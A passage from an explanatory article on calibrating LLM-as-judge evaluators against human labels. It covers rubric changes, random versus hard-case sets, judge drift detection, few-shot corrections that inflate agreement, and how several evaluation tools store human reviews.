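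Moving to version 4 is different because it changes what the score measures. Suppose 80% of replies passed in May under version 3, and 74% pass in June under version 4. If the team regrades May's replies under version 4 and only 70% pass, the product has improved by four points even though the reported pass rate fell. The team also needs to review the old human labels, just as it would when amending an assertion before release.

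Netflix's experts write guidelines that serve as both instructions for the human raters and starting rubrics for the judges. When the weekly review turns up a recurring problem, the experts revise the guidelines. This keeps the raters and judges on the same rules, but agreement figures from before and after the revision measure different things.

### Why hard cases need their own set

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of live traffic. The team's registry holds 200 randomly chosen cases and 100 disagreements that users and analysts reported. The judge agrees with the label on 190 of the random cases and none of the reported disagreements, so its agreement on the whole registry is 190 / 300, or about 63%.

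The figure will fall further if the team keeps adding reported disagreements. Another 140 would bring it to 190 / 440, or 43%, even though the judge hasn't changed. The team can't correct for this by reweighting the reported cases, because it doesn't know how likely each one was to be reported.

The combined figure can also rise when the judge gets worse. Suppose a new prompt resolves 60 of the 100 known disagreements. In the random sample of 200 cases, it resolves 6 of the 10 disagreements but causes 14 new ones. Agreement on the whole registry rises from 63% to 81%, while agreement on the random sample falls from 95% to 91%. In a sample of this size, that fall could be chance, but it isn't evidence of improvement.

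The team therefore needs a random sample for measurement and a separate set of hard cases for regression tests, which check that old mistakes don't come back. The random sample shows how often the judge agrees with people, and the team should renew it regularly because traffic changes. On the hard cases, the percentage matters less than which cases the new judge gets wrong. Anthropic recommends a similar division for testing agents. A regression suite should pass nearly 100% of the time, so any drop is a warning, while tests of new abilities should start with a low pass rate.

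A measurement sample can include extra rare cases as long as the team knows how many extra. Suppose the judge passes 97% of live traffic, and people reread 150 of its passes and 150 of its fails, both chosen at random. They disagree with 3 of the passes and 60 of the fails. Raw agreement is 237 / 300, or 79%. Weighted by the real shares of traffic, agreement is 0.97 × 98% + 0.03 × 60%, or about 97%. Netflix similarly draws its weekly sample from messages that passed at once, passed after revision, or never passed. Failures make up 54% of its main benchmark, far more than in its live messages, and Kong and colleagues warn that agreement on the benchmark does not indicate the live defect rate.

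Meta's experience is a good argument for checking live traffic directly. Its judges had been in production for more than a year, and the figures for their individual components looked acceptable. At the first audit against human labels on live conversations, their sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was −0.022 in judging whether the agent itself was at fault, where random guessing would score 0. By the last audit reported, the figure was 0.55. Guidelines, judges, reviewers and audit samples all changed in between, so Luo and Gao don't claim to know which change helped.

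### Has the judge changed, or the product?

A fresh random sample can't quickly explain a sudden drop like the one in MagicSchool's factual-accuracy scores. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge regrade a fixed set of old, human-labelled outputs at regular intervals. Because these outputs never change, any shift in the verdicts must come from the judge, not the product.

Li tested this with two real changes to a judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro without notice, the method detected a changed judge in all 60 runs. With a stricter judge prompt, it gave the right explanation in 110 of 120 runs. Testing a rolling average after every new result, a common practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed, because each test is another chance for noise to trigger an alarm.

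A team could use last quarter's random sample as its fixed set if nobody has tuned the judge on it. At MagicSchool, grading a hundred such replies could have shown within minutes that the upgraded model was failing answers that had passed the day before. But if the team changes the assertion, it has to relabel the fixed set and start a new baseline.

### Corrected cases in the judge's prompt

Corrected cases make good examples for a judge, and some tools add them automatically. LangSmith, LangChain's testing platform, inserts human corrections into the judge's prompt with the reviewer's explanation. According to LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*, LangSmith uses five examples by default and picks them at random if there are more. Potato's *judge alignment* documentation describes a command that adds corrections to the prompt, reruns the judge and reports a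 new kappa.

Testing the judge on the same cases can then inflate its measured agreement with people. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 80 of 100 labelled cases, and the team adds five of the other 20, with their human labels, to its prompt. Because the prompt now contains the answers to those five, agreement rises to 85%, even if the judge is no better on other cases.

If the team removes the five cases from the second test, it should also retest the old prompt on the remaining 95. With either prompt, the judge would agree on 80 of those 95, or 84%. Comparing that 84% with the old 80% would suggest an improvement only because the team removed five of the judge's mistakes. LangSmith picks its examples at random, so any corrected case could end up in the prompt, and a team that uses this feature should keep all corrected cases out of the test.

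LangSmith's alignment score has the same weakness as EvalGen's report card, because it measures agreement on the human labels the user consults while refining the judge's instructions. LangChain's *Improve LLM-as-judge evaluators using human feedback* warns about overfitting and advises users to add more labelled cases and test on those. The new cases give a fair result only if the team reports their score separately.

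Corrections can also make a judge too lenient. If a judge is too strict, every correction turns a fail into a pass, so the corrected examples in its prompt will all be passes. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, four graded examples and had it grade 200 answers to questions about videos. People accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 55% to 58% when its examples were balanced or mostly rejections, but 86% when three of the four were acceptances. On a second dataset, the same skew raised the judge's acceptance rate to 83%, while people accepted 63.5%.

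Ahmad and colleagues tried only one set of examples with that skew, and it also contained a different mix of questions. Stronger judges may be less affected by skewed examples. But balancing the examples and trying several sets of them takes almost no effort.

### How published tools store reviews

Judgment Labs' *Align a judge* describes a quick review in which the reviewer reads the judge's label and reasoning, chooses "Agree" or "Disagree" and, if necessary, supplies the right label. The tool can turn disagreements into suggested rubric changes, which a person has to publish. This kind of review is convenient for finding faults, but the agreement rate the tool displays is probably too high because the reviewer sees the judge's answer first. The tool can also save reviewed cases as a dataset, but each case appears only once even if it has several reviews, so the team should record any conflicts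 between reviews elsewhere.

Langfuse stores the expected answer with each case and keeps versions of the judge's prompt. Its sample report compares the judge's verdicts with the expected answers on 35 conversations and finds one disagreement, about emailing the chief executive. It recommends releasing the judge, which caught 13 of 14 escalations, clearing a 90% threshold. With so few escalations, the true rate could be from about 69% to 99%. For human review, Langfuse's *Annotation Queues* let experts add scores, comments and a corrected output. Teams that review cases in their own software can import their verdicts, and Langfuse's *Build a human-in-the-loop scoring workflow* explains how the platform checks that the verdicts fit the agreed format.

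AgentX, a platform for monitoring AI agents, collects evidence from three sources: reports of what later happened, votes from users, and human labels on traffic that raised no alarm. These labels can reveal bad answers that the judge passed and nobody complained about. When several sources cover the same case, a person's revised score takes precedence because it comes with a reason. That is a sensible default for questions of quality. But a reviewer who reads only a conversation about a refund may call it a success when the payment system shows that the refund never went through. In that case, the report of what happened should take precedence.

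Before publishing a proposed rubric, AgentX also tests it by rerunning the judge on cases the judge previously got wrong and on a control group it got right. In AgentX's example, the new rubric fixes 3 of 5 old mistakes and keeps 4 of 5 correct verdicts, which AgentX reports as a net gain of two. By default, AgentX blocks a rubric that scores worse than the old one, and it records whether anyone has overridden the check.

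A net gain of two in the test can still mean a large loss in live traffic, because the test has equal numbers of cases the old judge got right and wrong, and live traffic doesn't. If the old judge was right on 95% of live cases and these rates held, agreement would fall to 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 60%, or 79%. Losing just over 3% of the correct verdicts would cancel the entire gain, and five control cases can't detect a loss that small. The tool also tests the new rubric on the same mistakes it used to write it, so the three fixes may not carry over to new cases. To trust the result, a team would need a few hundred random controls and some fresh mistakes.

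Pydantic's *Human Review* says teams can fill its queues with a random quality sample or with cases that another signal has picked out. If a team mixes the two in one queue without recording how each case was chosen, it can no longer calculate how often the judge agrees with human reviewers on ordinary traffic.

Anthropic's January 2026 guide gives less detail about storage but more about routine upkeep. It suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, turning users' reports into new tests, and reading a sample of agents' records every week. It reserves larger human studies for calibrating judges and for subjective outputs. It also recommends that a dedicated team own the testing infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts contribute most of the tasks.

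According to the guide, occasional human review is enough once a judge is reliable, but the guide includes no way for a team to notice when the judge stops being reliable. Netflix checks for this by requiring the judge to score no more than two standard deviations below the average human rater on each measure. Suppose three raters catch 95%, 85% and 75% of the bad messages. Their average is 85% and the standard deviation is 10 points, so a judge that catches 65% would still be acceptable. The rule lowers the required score in difficult weeks, as Netflix intended, but it also does so when raters are careless. Adding a fixed minimum would prevent that.
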